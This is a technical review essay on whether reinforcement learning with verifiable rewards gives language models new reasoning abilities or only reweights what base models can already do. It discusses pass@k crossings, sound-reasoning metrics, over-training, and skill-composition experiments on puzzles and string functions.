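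| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The models could still solve most of the problems their starting models could, but each lost more problems than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 problems, only nine of them in mathematics.

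Some of this turnover must be luck. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of that length has a 63% chance of containing a success, so nearly half the time, only one of two such runs would solve it. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The figures for Phi-4 are compatible with that but the figures for ProRL are not, so the net loss is real for some models and doubtful for others. Luck also makes it risky to treat any one newly solved problem as proof of a new ability.

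On Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, the same training had very different effects. In graph colouring, the model must assign colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved.

| Puzzle | One attempt, starting model | One attempt, ProRL | Largest budget | Starting model | ProRL |
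|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Transforming rows of digits | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The hard graph-colouring set is the clearest case of reweighting. The starting model could already solve every puzzle given enough attempts, and ProRL does nearly as well with one attempt as the starting model does with 2,048. On family relationships and leg counting, training improved single-attempt performance but left the model unable to solve some puzzles it could solve before.

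ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts on three kinds of puzzle, but the three are not equally good evidence of a new ability. On graph colouring with 20 points, the starting model rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 76% at 2,048 and 90% at 4,096, and it would probably have caught up given a few thousand more. On Boxnet, where the answer must be a list in a strict data format, the gap widened from 7 percentage points at one attempt to 15 at 16,384.

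Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains may have come from training making the model better at combining operations it could already perform separately, or at writing answers in a form the checker accepts. They had tried to limit the effect of format by clarifying the instructions and accepting more answer formats. ProRL's training had also included Reasoning Gym data, so its results on these puzzles are better evidence of what it learned from practice on a task than of whether its ability carries over to other tasks.

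Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems with either DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, or supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with a single attempt and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.1%.

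Fine-tuning and DAPO used the same problems, but fine-tuning also received worked solutions, and a model should be expected to learn new things from demonstrations that contain them. The comparison still shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had room to improve at 256 attempts, so DAPO's failure to improve it on most benchmarks cannot be explained by the base model already having solved everything within its capacity.

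### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the crossing comes from the pass@k measure. Pass@k gives full credit for a correct answer even when the reasoning is faulty, and at large k base models have many more chances to reach a correct answer this way. They propose CoT-pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought.

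One of their examples is a 2024 AIME problem that asks for a distance inside a tetrahedron. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes a wrong formula for the volume and fills a matrix with wrong entries. It then skips the calculation, writes that the values have been calculated, and gives the right answer, 104. The model may have memorized the answer from its pretraining text, since none of its written work leads to it. Ordinary pass@k counts the problem as solved.

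Hundreds of thousands of solutions were too many to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had a language model judge each one three times. The model had 8 billion weights, and DeepSeek had distilled it from a later version of R1. The researchers reported results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which was trained from it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as usual. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the cutoff for the base model's training data.

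The trained model did not lead on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and a set of problems from the 2023 AMC, another school competition, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, so the trained model had little room to do better. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had measured their 9-point gap, the trained model showed no improvement over the base model even under the new measure. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data. It contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers.

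They also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers favours correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and c the share of attempts that are sound. In a large group of rollouts, GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of

(1 − c)(α − β)/s,

and unsound ones −c(α − β)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 90%, β = 10% and c = 20%, sound attempts average +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Whenever α is greater than β, training pushes towards sound reasoning although the checker never looks at it.

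The proof is compatible with reweighting because it concerns the share of sound attempts among those the model already writes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge an exception: if a bad habit produces the right answer more often than careful reasoning does, training reinforces the habit. In their reproduction of DAPO's training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained flawed reasoning.

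There are two good replies to the objection that the base model reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. First, the curves also cross in programming, where incorrect solutions rarely count as successes. Second, in the AIME solutions checked by hand, the base model produced sound reasoning for at least as many hard problems as the trained model, though that sample was tiny and came from a pair of smaller models.

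The judge may also favour the trained model, because the judge's instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors. Wu and colleagues found that when the same two models took the 2024 AIME, the base model's answers averaged 1,247 tokens and DAPO-32B's averaged 6,908. Such a judge is likely to fail a terse solution more often than a full one, even if both are based on a sound idea. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts on difficult problems by hand, but it would be fairer to have a panel mark both models' solutions without knowing which model wrote each one.

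Still, lucky or memorized answers clearly inflate the base model's score on the AIME, so the crossing there is weaker evidence than it first appeared. The objection is much weaker for the programming results.

### Training past the point of benefit

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls during ordinary training. They argue that this doesn't show the model learned nothing new, because most ordinary training happens where pass@256 cannot improve.

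Suppose training samples eight rollouts of a problem and one succeeds. The natural estimate of the model's success rate is 1/8. The chance that 256 attempts would all fail is then (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10^−15, so

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1.

The problem already counts as solved under pass@256. More training on it can raise the accuracy of a single attempt from 12.5% towards 100%, but it cannot improve the pass@256 score. It can also do harm, because each update makes the model more likely to produce the solutions it already samples most often, and changes weights that the model also uses for other problems. Chen and colleagues call this over-training.

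Pass@256 can rise substantially only on problems where all eight attempts fail. Basic GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, so it can improve the model's performance on them only indirectly, through what the model learns from other problems.

One success in eight is a rough estimate, and the true rate may be much lower. At a true rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts still contains a success about 8% of the time, and pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. Chen and colleagues allow for this by treating every success rate as equally likely before the eight attempts and averaging over the rates that fit the result. The argument still holds after this correction, because a small increase in the success rate raises pass@256 about 33 times as much on a problem with no successes as on a problem with one.

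To see the effect in practice, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, meaning 20 passes through the whole set. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. On Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the average results at two points in training were:

| | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
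|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Over the last three-quarters of training, the model's score on a single attempt barely improved, and its score with 256 attempts fell by 4.6 points. Someone comparing only finished models would attribute that loss to reinforcement learning in general, although most of the benefit came before the loss.

The researchers then looked for gains that might not show up in the average. They took the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and tested them again after each epoch. A fair number became solvable, most of them early on, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Some problems will be solved on a retest by luck alone. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the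 next 256. Chen and colleagues recognise this and include an analysis of sampling noise.

In a second, more informative experiment, each training run used only problems with a particular number of successes in eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

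This result refutes the idea that reinforcement learning can never raise pass@256 above the base model's. It is less clear whether the model discovered anything. When every attempt in a group fails, there is no correct attempt to reinforce. The update can only make those attempts less likely, which moves probability to everything else the model might write. This would make the base model's rare solutions more common without producing any new strategy.

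Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that gives most weight to unsolved problems. At 256 attempts, the trained model matched or beat the base model on all four benchmarks. But the margin was at most 0.4 points on three of them, and the 10-point gain on the fourth, the 2025 AIME, amounts to three problems out of 30. They tested only one model size and one training set.

Results from the other groups support this timing. Wu and colleagues tracked a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model during DAPO training. Its pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 70.0% to 73.3% at several checkpoints, but had fallen to 66.7% by step 300. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 declined steadily with longer training.

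The same groups' results are less encouraging about the size of the gains. The problem-by-problem counts record gains and losses separately, so losses cannot cancel out gains as they do in an average. Even so, only 48 of the 2,436 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v2 could solve were newly solved. These counts describe only the finished model, which may have solved other new problems midway through training and then lost the ability to solve them, so they do not fully answer Chen and colleagues.

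### What a crossing curve can establish

When the trained model falls behind the base model at large k, its chance of a correct answer must have dropped on at least some problems. Ideal reweighting never lowers that chance, so, as Wu and colleagues prove, a model trained that way would do at least as well as its base model at every k. If the two curves cross, real training has departed from ideal reweighting, but the crossing does not directly show whether the model also learned something new. Suppose the made-up test had two problems like B and a fourth problem that only the trained model could solve. The trained model would have learned something new, but with enough attempts it would solve two of the four problems and the base model would solve three, so the curves would still cross.

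Pass@k also doesn't record how a model solved a problem. If a base model finds an answer by working through every case and a trained model finds it with a short algebraic argument, both get the same credit. Training could therefore replace one strategy with a better one on every problem in a benchmark without changing pass@k at large k.

The test also sets a high bar for discovery. If one success in 8,192 attempts puts a problem within the base model's reach, then move 37, at about 1 chance in 10,000, was probably within reach of imitation too. So if move 37 counts as a discovery, a language model's solution can count as one even when its base model produces it once in several thousand attempts. Finding that one attempt also requires a checker. Without one, a user of the starting model gets correct answers to hard graph-colouring puzzles 12% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

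If a model fails every time, we can only put an upper limit on its success rate. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3%, or 1 in 340 |
| 8,192 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,700 |

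Testing a model with too few attempts can understate what it can solve. On the dice puzzles in Reasoning Gym, ProRL's starting model solved none with four attempts per puzzle, 48% with 1,024, and all of them with 8,192. A tester who stopped at 1,024 would have wrongly concluded that about half the puzzles were beyond the model.

Repeated failure is also ambiguous. If a base model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10^50. At the first rate, the model could find the solution with somewhat more samples, but at the second it never would in practice. If training made a solution that rare routine, there would be a strong case that it had created an ability.

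Failures can also come from the way researchers draw the samples. Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues all test at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p setting of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on a choice between two tokens, and the base model gives the right one a probability of 10%. Sampling software normally applies the temperature first, which lowers this to about 2.5%. The wrong token then has 97.5%, so the cut-off removes the right one, and the base model can never write the solution at these settings, however many attempts it gets. If training raises the right token from 10% to 20%, it has a probability of about 9% after the temperature is applied and survives the cut-off. The problem may then be counted as one the model learned to solve through training.

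## The case that new skills are built from old ones

A base model that fails a problem thousands of times may lack a step that the solution needs, or it may be able to do each step but almost never get them all right in the same attempt. On the third view of reinforcement learning, the second situation is common. Training can then produce a new ability without adding any elementary steps, by making the model reliable at composition, or chaining skills it already has. Most of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks, because these let researchers control which skills a model has before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers agree that training can lengthen the chains of skills a model can complete, but they disagree about whether it can teach a model to chain skills in the first place.

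### Why long chains fail

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the solution with probability p^20.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004%, or about 1 in 27,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 60% to 95% makes each step about 1.6 times as likely to succeed, but it makes the whole solution nearly 10,000 times as likely. At 60%, the model would usually fail 1,024 attempts in a row, and a tester could easily conclude that it had no ability to solve the problem.

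Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the term "multiplicative barrier" for the way errors compound across the steps of a problem. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 16.8% of the time. A tester who looks only at whole problems would mistake this improvement in existing skills for a new skill.

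To test the idea, the researchers set problems in four systems of symbols, each with its own rule for combining two elements. In one system, an element is a row of three letters, and the model adds the letters in matching positions, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on, starting again at A after Z. For example, combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers took Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, most of them already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and used GRPO to train them on problems with a single operation. They then tested the models on problems with two to five.

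The starting models had failed some of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and within that group they succeeded 60% of the time on average. Luck cannot explain this improvement, since a model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a success rate below about 2.3%. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

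Wang and colleagues conclude too much when they treat 128 failures as proof that a model lacks an ability. In their own example, a success rate of 0.24% gives a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. Someone who thinks training only reweights what a model can already do could accept their whole account and say that the model always had the solution and now produces it more often.

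It would be odd to call the result a new strategy, because the model can solve these problems by working through the operations one at a time.

Better execution is the more accurate description, but execution can decide which strategy training favours. Suppose a model can either guess an answer with a 1% chance of success or attempt a 20-step derivation. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, guessing earns far more reward, and training would discourage the derivation. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, the derivation earns 36 times as much reward as guessing. Practice on short problems could therefore lead a model to a strategy that it would have abandoned had it started with long ones.

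A change of strategy can also overcome the barrier when the steps themselves do not improve. A model might still get each step right 60% of the time, but detect 80% of its mistakes and redo those steps. Each step then ends up right with probability 0.6/(1 − 0.4 × 0.8), or 88%, and the 20-step solution succeeds about 8% of the time instead of 0.004%. The formula p^20 assumes that no mistake is corrected, so it understates what a model can do once it has learned when to recheck.

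### Composing invented functions

A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning can teach composition itself. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that transform strings of characters. For example, one removes vowels, and another removes any letter that repeats the one before it. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model cannot guess from the names what they do. Their order also matters. Removing repeats from "noon" gives "non", and then removing the vowels gives "nn", but the opposite order gives "n".

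The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned, and taught the functions separately from their composition.

1. The model saw the code of one function at a time and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. The model could then apply a function knowing only its name.
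2. The researchers split the functions into two groups and trained the model further on problems from the first group, without showing any code. In the reinforcement learning runs, only the correct final string earned a reward. They then tested the model on compositions of functions from the second group.

| Training in the second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
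| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

With four functions, accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%, although the training had never gone beyond two.

The multiplicative barrier cannot explain the first row. That model got single functions right about 90% of the time, so with independent mistakes alone it would have scored about 81% on two functions and 73% on three. It scored far lower because it was not composing the functions. In a language model's classification of the answers to three-function problems, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the composition, and most of the rest came from misreading how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems,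 the model no longer ignored the composition, and its most common error was a mistake inside a single function.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same two-function problems, but fine-tuning only copied successes, while reinforcement learning also made failed attempts less likely. This may be why reinforcement learning got rid of the model's habit of stopping after one function. The comparison does not show that humans could not demonstrate composition, because the demonstrations all came from the model itself, and anyone could write out "apply the inner function, then the outer one".

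It is also unclear whether composition was new to Llama. Its pretraining text must have contained plenty of nested function calls, and fine-tuning on 116,000 examples with one function each may have taught it to stop after the first. In that case, reinforcement learning would have restored an old skill. Comparing the original Llama with the fine-tuned version on nested functions whose code is visible would help settle this.

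Yuan and colleagues also compared the models over many attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in Yang Yue and colleagues' results. On problems with five functions, the lead widened from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks consist largely of problems that base models can already solve, so models can do well in training without learning much that is new.

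The skill carried over to Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target, although none of the models received reinforcement learning on it. A model that had learned only the game's basic operations solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included two-function compositions raised it to 35%. A model with the same composition training that had not learned Countdown's basic operations failed completely. The transfer may reflect an abstract idea of composition, or the model may have learned to keep working until it had dealt with every part of a problem, which would help in both tasks.

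### Selecting and improving strategies

In the experiments reported in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), however, reinforcement learning chose among strategies and strengthened them but never produced a new one.

Their main task is arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around to 0 after 10 (a finite field). Arbitrary symbols replace the numbers so that the model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already fine-tuned) cannot rely on familiar sums. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations, and asks for the result. For example, starting at 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result, and asks for the starting number.

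The forward strategy applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation. The backward strategy starts from the last operation and undoes each in turn, which suits inversion. A solver can use either strategy on the other kind of problem by building up an equation, but this is harder. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, all for problems with two to five operations. They then applied GRPO to problems with six to nine operations.

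| Strategies taught | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, evaluation only | After, inversion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 57.0% | 58.3% | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | 24.5% | 50.8% | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

Models taught one strategy levelled off at about 60% or 50%, while those taught both reached at least 95%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute most of the difference to strategy selection. The model taught both strategies at first chose between them at random, but within about 40 training steps it learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. The reweighting formula predicts this change for each training problem, but it doesn't predict that the model would also choose correctly on new problems.

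When 90% of the training problems were evaluations, the share of forward solutions rose to match. Someone who counted only forward solutions would have reported that training amplified a habit, but the model was selecting strategies to suit the problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the growth of backtracking in DeepSeek's R1 may have a similar cause.

The paper's second mechanism, strategy improvement, is slower. The model taught only the backward strategy had no other strategy to select, yet its accuracy on inversion problems rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. If mistakes are independent and problems average 7.5 operations, the accuracy of each operation rose from about 88% to 99.5%, enough to overcome the multiplicative barrier. The improvement required practice on hard problems. Training the same model on problems with two to five operations lowered its overall score on the longer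 ones from 24.5% to 18.4%.

The forward-only model never improved on inversion problems, although schoolchildren learn to undo operations. It clearly failed to discover a strategy, but the setting was narrow. The model was small, and fine-tuning had taken it through the same 2,048 solutions up to 20 times, which probably left little variety for reinforcement learning to work with. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that longer training on harder problems may produce new abilities, and they consider how this happens to be perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

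They also tested composition, using problems in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. If the fine-tuning had included two-part examples, reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model had all the component skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

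### What could reconcile the two results

The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 8 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
| Shortest composed problem in reinforcement learning | Two functions | Three parts, each with one or two operations |
| Training problems | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 8 |
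| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The length of the shortest problem is probably the most important factor. Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so some rollouts earned a reward from the start. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had no problems that easy to start with. This matters because when every rollout in a GRPO group fails, the model learns nothing from it. Suppose a model carries a result from one part to the next correctly 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It solves a two-part problem in 10% of attempts, so a group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of containing a success. It solves a three-part problem in 1% of attempts and a five-part problem in 0.01%, so a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing a success on the three-part problem and less than a 0.1% chance on the five-part problem.

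If this explanation is right, both results follow from the same rule, that reinforcement learning can extend composition once a model occasionally succeeds at it. Those first successes can come from two-part examples in fine-tuning or from easy two-part problems in reinforcement learning. A direct test would give Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model two-part problems during reinforcement learning and start Yuan and colleagues' model on problems with three to five functions. Measuring how often each model solved the composed problems beforehand would make the results easier to interpret. If the smaller model still failed to learn from two-part problems it sometimes solved, its size or its narrow fine-tuning would be the more likely cause.

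### Practising the parts or the whole

*OMEGA* (2025) reports that practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to learn to combine them. After reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed problems that required two together. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills.

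*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. In a single-operation problem, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed problem, it might then have to delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The researchers trained one copy of each model on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps.

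Practice on sequences of operations generally improved performance on both sequences and single operations, but practice on single operations did not reliably help with sequences. The difference was greatest when a problem split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. Models were nearly perfect on the single operations, but the copy trained only on those soon fell to almost zero accuracy as the composed problems grew longer. The copy trained on composed problems did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

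He and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on worked solutions that a program had generated. The model did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but much worse on larger ones. Demonstrations were easy to produce in this case, and the advantage of reinforcement learning was that the skill generalized better to larger problems.

Their mathematical explanation adds to the multiplicative barrier. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations during practice. Under their assumptions, the chance of failing a problem with T steps is at most C × ε, where C is larger when practice covers the situations in the chain less well. If the mix of situations is the same, C equals T, so an error rate of 1% over 20 steps gives at most a 20% chance of failure. If some situation is five times as common in chains as in practice, C rises to at least 100, and the bound reaches at least 100%, which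 guarantees nothing. Such a mismatch could account for part of the shortfall in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, because strings in the middle of a composition may be longer or stranger than those the model saw when it learned each function.

These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose models practised only single operations and became better at chains. One likely reason is that the starting models lacked different skills. Wang and colleagues' models began with very low scores on single operations, and the test problems repeated one operation whose result had the same form as its inputs. Yuan and colleagues' model was good at single functions but did not combine them. Comparing a model's accuracy on whole problems with the product of its accuracies on the steps can show which skill it lacks. If the two are close, the model needs practice on the steps, and if accuracy on whole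 problems is much lower, it needs practice combining them. These differences cannot fully explain the conflict, though, because He and colleagues found only marginal gains from single-operation practice even when the sequence repeated one operation.

*Composition-RL* (2026) describes a way to give models practice on combinations by joining two existing problems, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. The table gives accuracy on chains of three problems, averaged over eight attempts.

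| Size of model (weights) | Trained on the original problems | Trained with joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, practice on chains of two improved performance on chains of three. But the models trained on the original problems already succeeded in 40% to 70% of attempts, so training on joined pairs made an existing ability more reliable. Some of the gain may also come from a stricter reward. A model can rarely reach the final answer to a joined problem without getting the first part right, so rewarding the final answer indirectly checks the first part too.

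### Finding the right combination

In the game Countdown, a model has to find the combination of operations itself, whereas a string problem states which functions to apply and in what order. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the game in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* to separate using a familiar procedure on longer problems from combining familiar operations in a new way. Other studies often mix the two.

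One study of arithmetic puzzles represents each solution as a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation wherever two branches meet. Replacing the numbers with letters gives a pattern, so 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24 has the pattern A/(B − C/D). The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles at least once.

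To test new combinations, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The 1.5-billion-weight model still learned to produce these patterns. Before training, it could write them but very rarely did so on puzzles where they gave the right answer, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training. So training taught the model when to use patterns it could already write.

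However, the model may occasionally have been rewarded for using held-out patterns during training, because many puzzles have more than one solution. The numbers 6, 3 and 2 make 4 as 6 × 2/3, but also as 6/3 + 2, which uses the held-out pattern. This could not have happened if the researchers also removed such puzzles.

Some combinations were much harder to learn than others. Among four-number patterns whose last operation is a division, the 1.5-billion-weight model was right 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another, 77% when it divided a three-number expression by a single number, and 61% when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. Park, Kaur and Arora attribute the last result to a "lookahead bottleneck". In 8/(3 − 8/3), the model has to write "8 divided by" before it has written the expression in parentheses that makes this a good first step. A model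 can try out that expression in its chain of thought first, so the bottleneck is not absolute, and the gap was smaller in the largest model. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of difficulty, so the puzzles alone do not explain the pattern.

The bottleneck matters for discovery because an unusual first step may prove useful only much later, and basic GRPO does not search ahead as AlphaGo does. In a preliminary study of formal theorem proving, Park, Kaur and Arora found a similar preference in a model trained by reinforcement learning. It favoured proofs that split into balanced parts and avoided those that left the complicated part until last.

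### When a strategy does not carry over

A model may learn a good strategy and still fail to use it on unfamiliar problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, reversed Yuan and colleagues' task. The model is given the code of a string function and one output, and must find several inputs that produce that output. A simple function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5. For the output 23, the first digit must be 2 or 7 and the second 3 or 8, so the solutions are 23, 28, 73 and 78. Pang and Wang call this method derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess complete strings and test them, which quickly becomes impractical as strings get longer, since there are a million six-digit strings.

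Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, was trained on 18 functions and tested on six others. When the problems were otherwise like those in training, it was right about 90% of the time and used derivation in 85% of its answers. When the outputs were longer, or the function changed the length of the string, it used derivation less than half the time and fell back on enumeration. Its accuracy was 6% when the function changed the string's length. In most failures, the model guessed in a loop until it reached its length limit.

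The model could clearly derive solutions, and its reward had come from doing so, but it had not learned to choose derivation whenever the problem called for it. Pang and Wang found a possible reason. On the unfamiliar problems, a simple classifier could predict the strategy from the model's internal activity better than chance before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests that the model was choosing a strategy before it had analysed the function.

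Pang and Wang remedied this by replacing half of the training problems with ones that had exactly one solution, even though the test problems asked for several. This almost doubled the use of derivation on the unfamiliar problems and greatly improved accuracy. They argue that when only one answer is right, guessing rarely earns a reward, so training favors derivation more strongly. Raising the share of single-solution problems to three-quarters increased the use of derivation further, but accuracy was lower than with the even mix. The model made arithmetic mistakes and had less practice at finding several answers.

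## How exploration and the starting model limit discovery

A reward can reinforce only what a model tries, so discovery depends on how far its attempts stray from what it usually does. In many experiments they don't stray far. Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue in a blog post that this is mostly because of how developers currently use reinforcement learning, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They accept that training mainly sharpens the base model when answers must be short (under about 8,000 tokens), the training problems are narrow and the reward is either 0 or 1. The easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat whatever has already succeeded, which they call a "rich-gets-richer" effect. They expect discovery when training encourages a model to chain skills it already has, such as proposing a solution, checking it and revising it.

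### When every attempt fails

GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail, which *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) calls a learning cliff. Suppose the base model uses the right strategy once in a million attempts and fails the rest of the time. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes the strategy is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^8, or about 1 in 125,000.

Whether such a strategy is out of reach depends on how many problems it works on. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 48 problems per training step and 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts per step. If the strategy works on every training problem, the first success takes about 1,300 steps on average, which a patient developer could run. If it works on only one of the paper's 742 training problems, the average is nearly a million steps.

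One success is not enough either. If a cap limits each update to a 20% increase, the probability of success rises from 1 to 1.2 in a million, and the next success still takes about 104,000 groups on average. Meanwhile, training keeps reinforcing other behaviour on easier problems.

*POPE* (2026) tested whether more varied output helps a model learn to solve hard problems. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a set of problems, most of which the model could not solve at first. Ordinary training eventually produced some reward on about 6% of them. Encouraging more exploration at each token left the share of problems with no success in eight attempts about the same. This is unsurprising for long solutions, because adding randomness to each of many choices makes a fully correct sequence less likely.

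Reinforcement learning can reach a rare strategy more easily if each step towards it increases the reward. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of tries and can always tell whether a try has worked, but tries again after only 10% of failures. Twenty tries in one answer would give it an 88% chance of success. The probability that it would keep going through 19 failures is 10^−19, so no training run would sample that behaviour at the start. But a single retry already raises the chance of success from 10% to 19%, and a second raises it to 27%. Training can therefore favour retrying from the beginning, and long chains of tries become common as retrying becomes more frequent.

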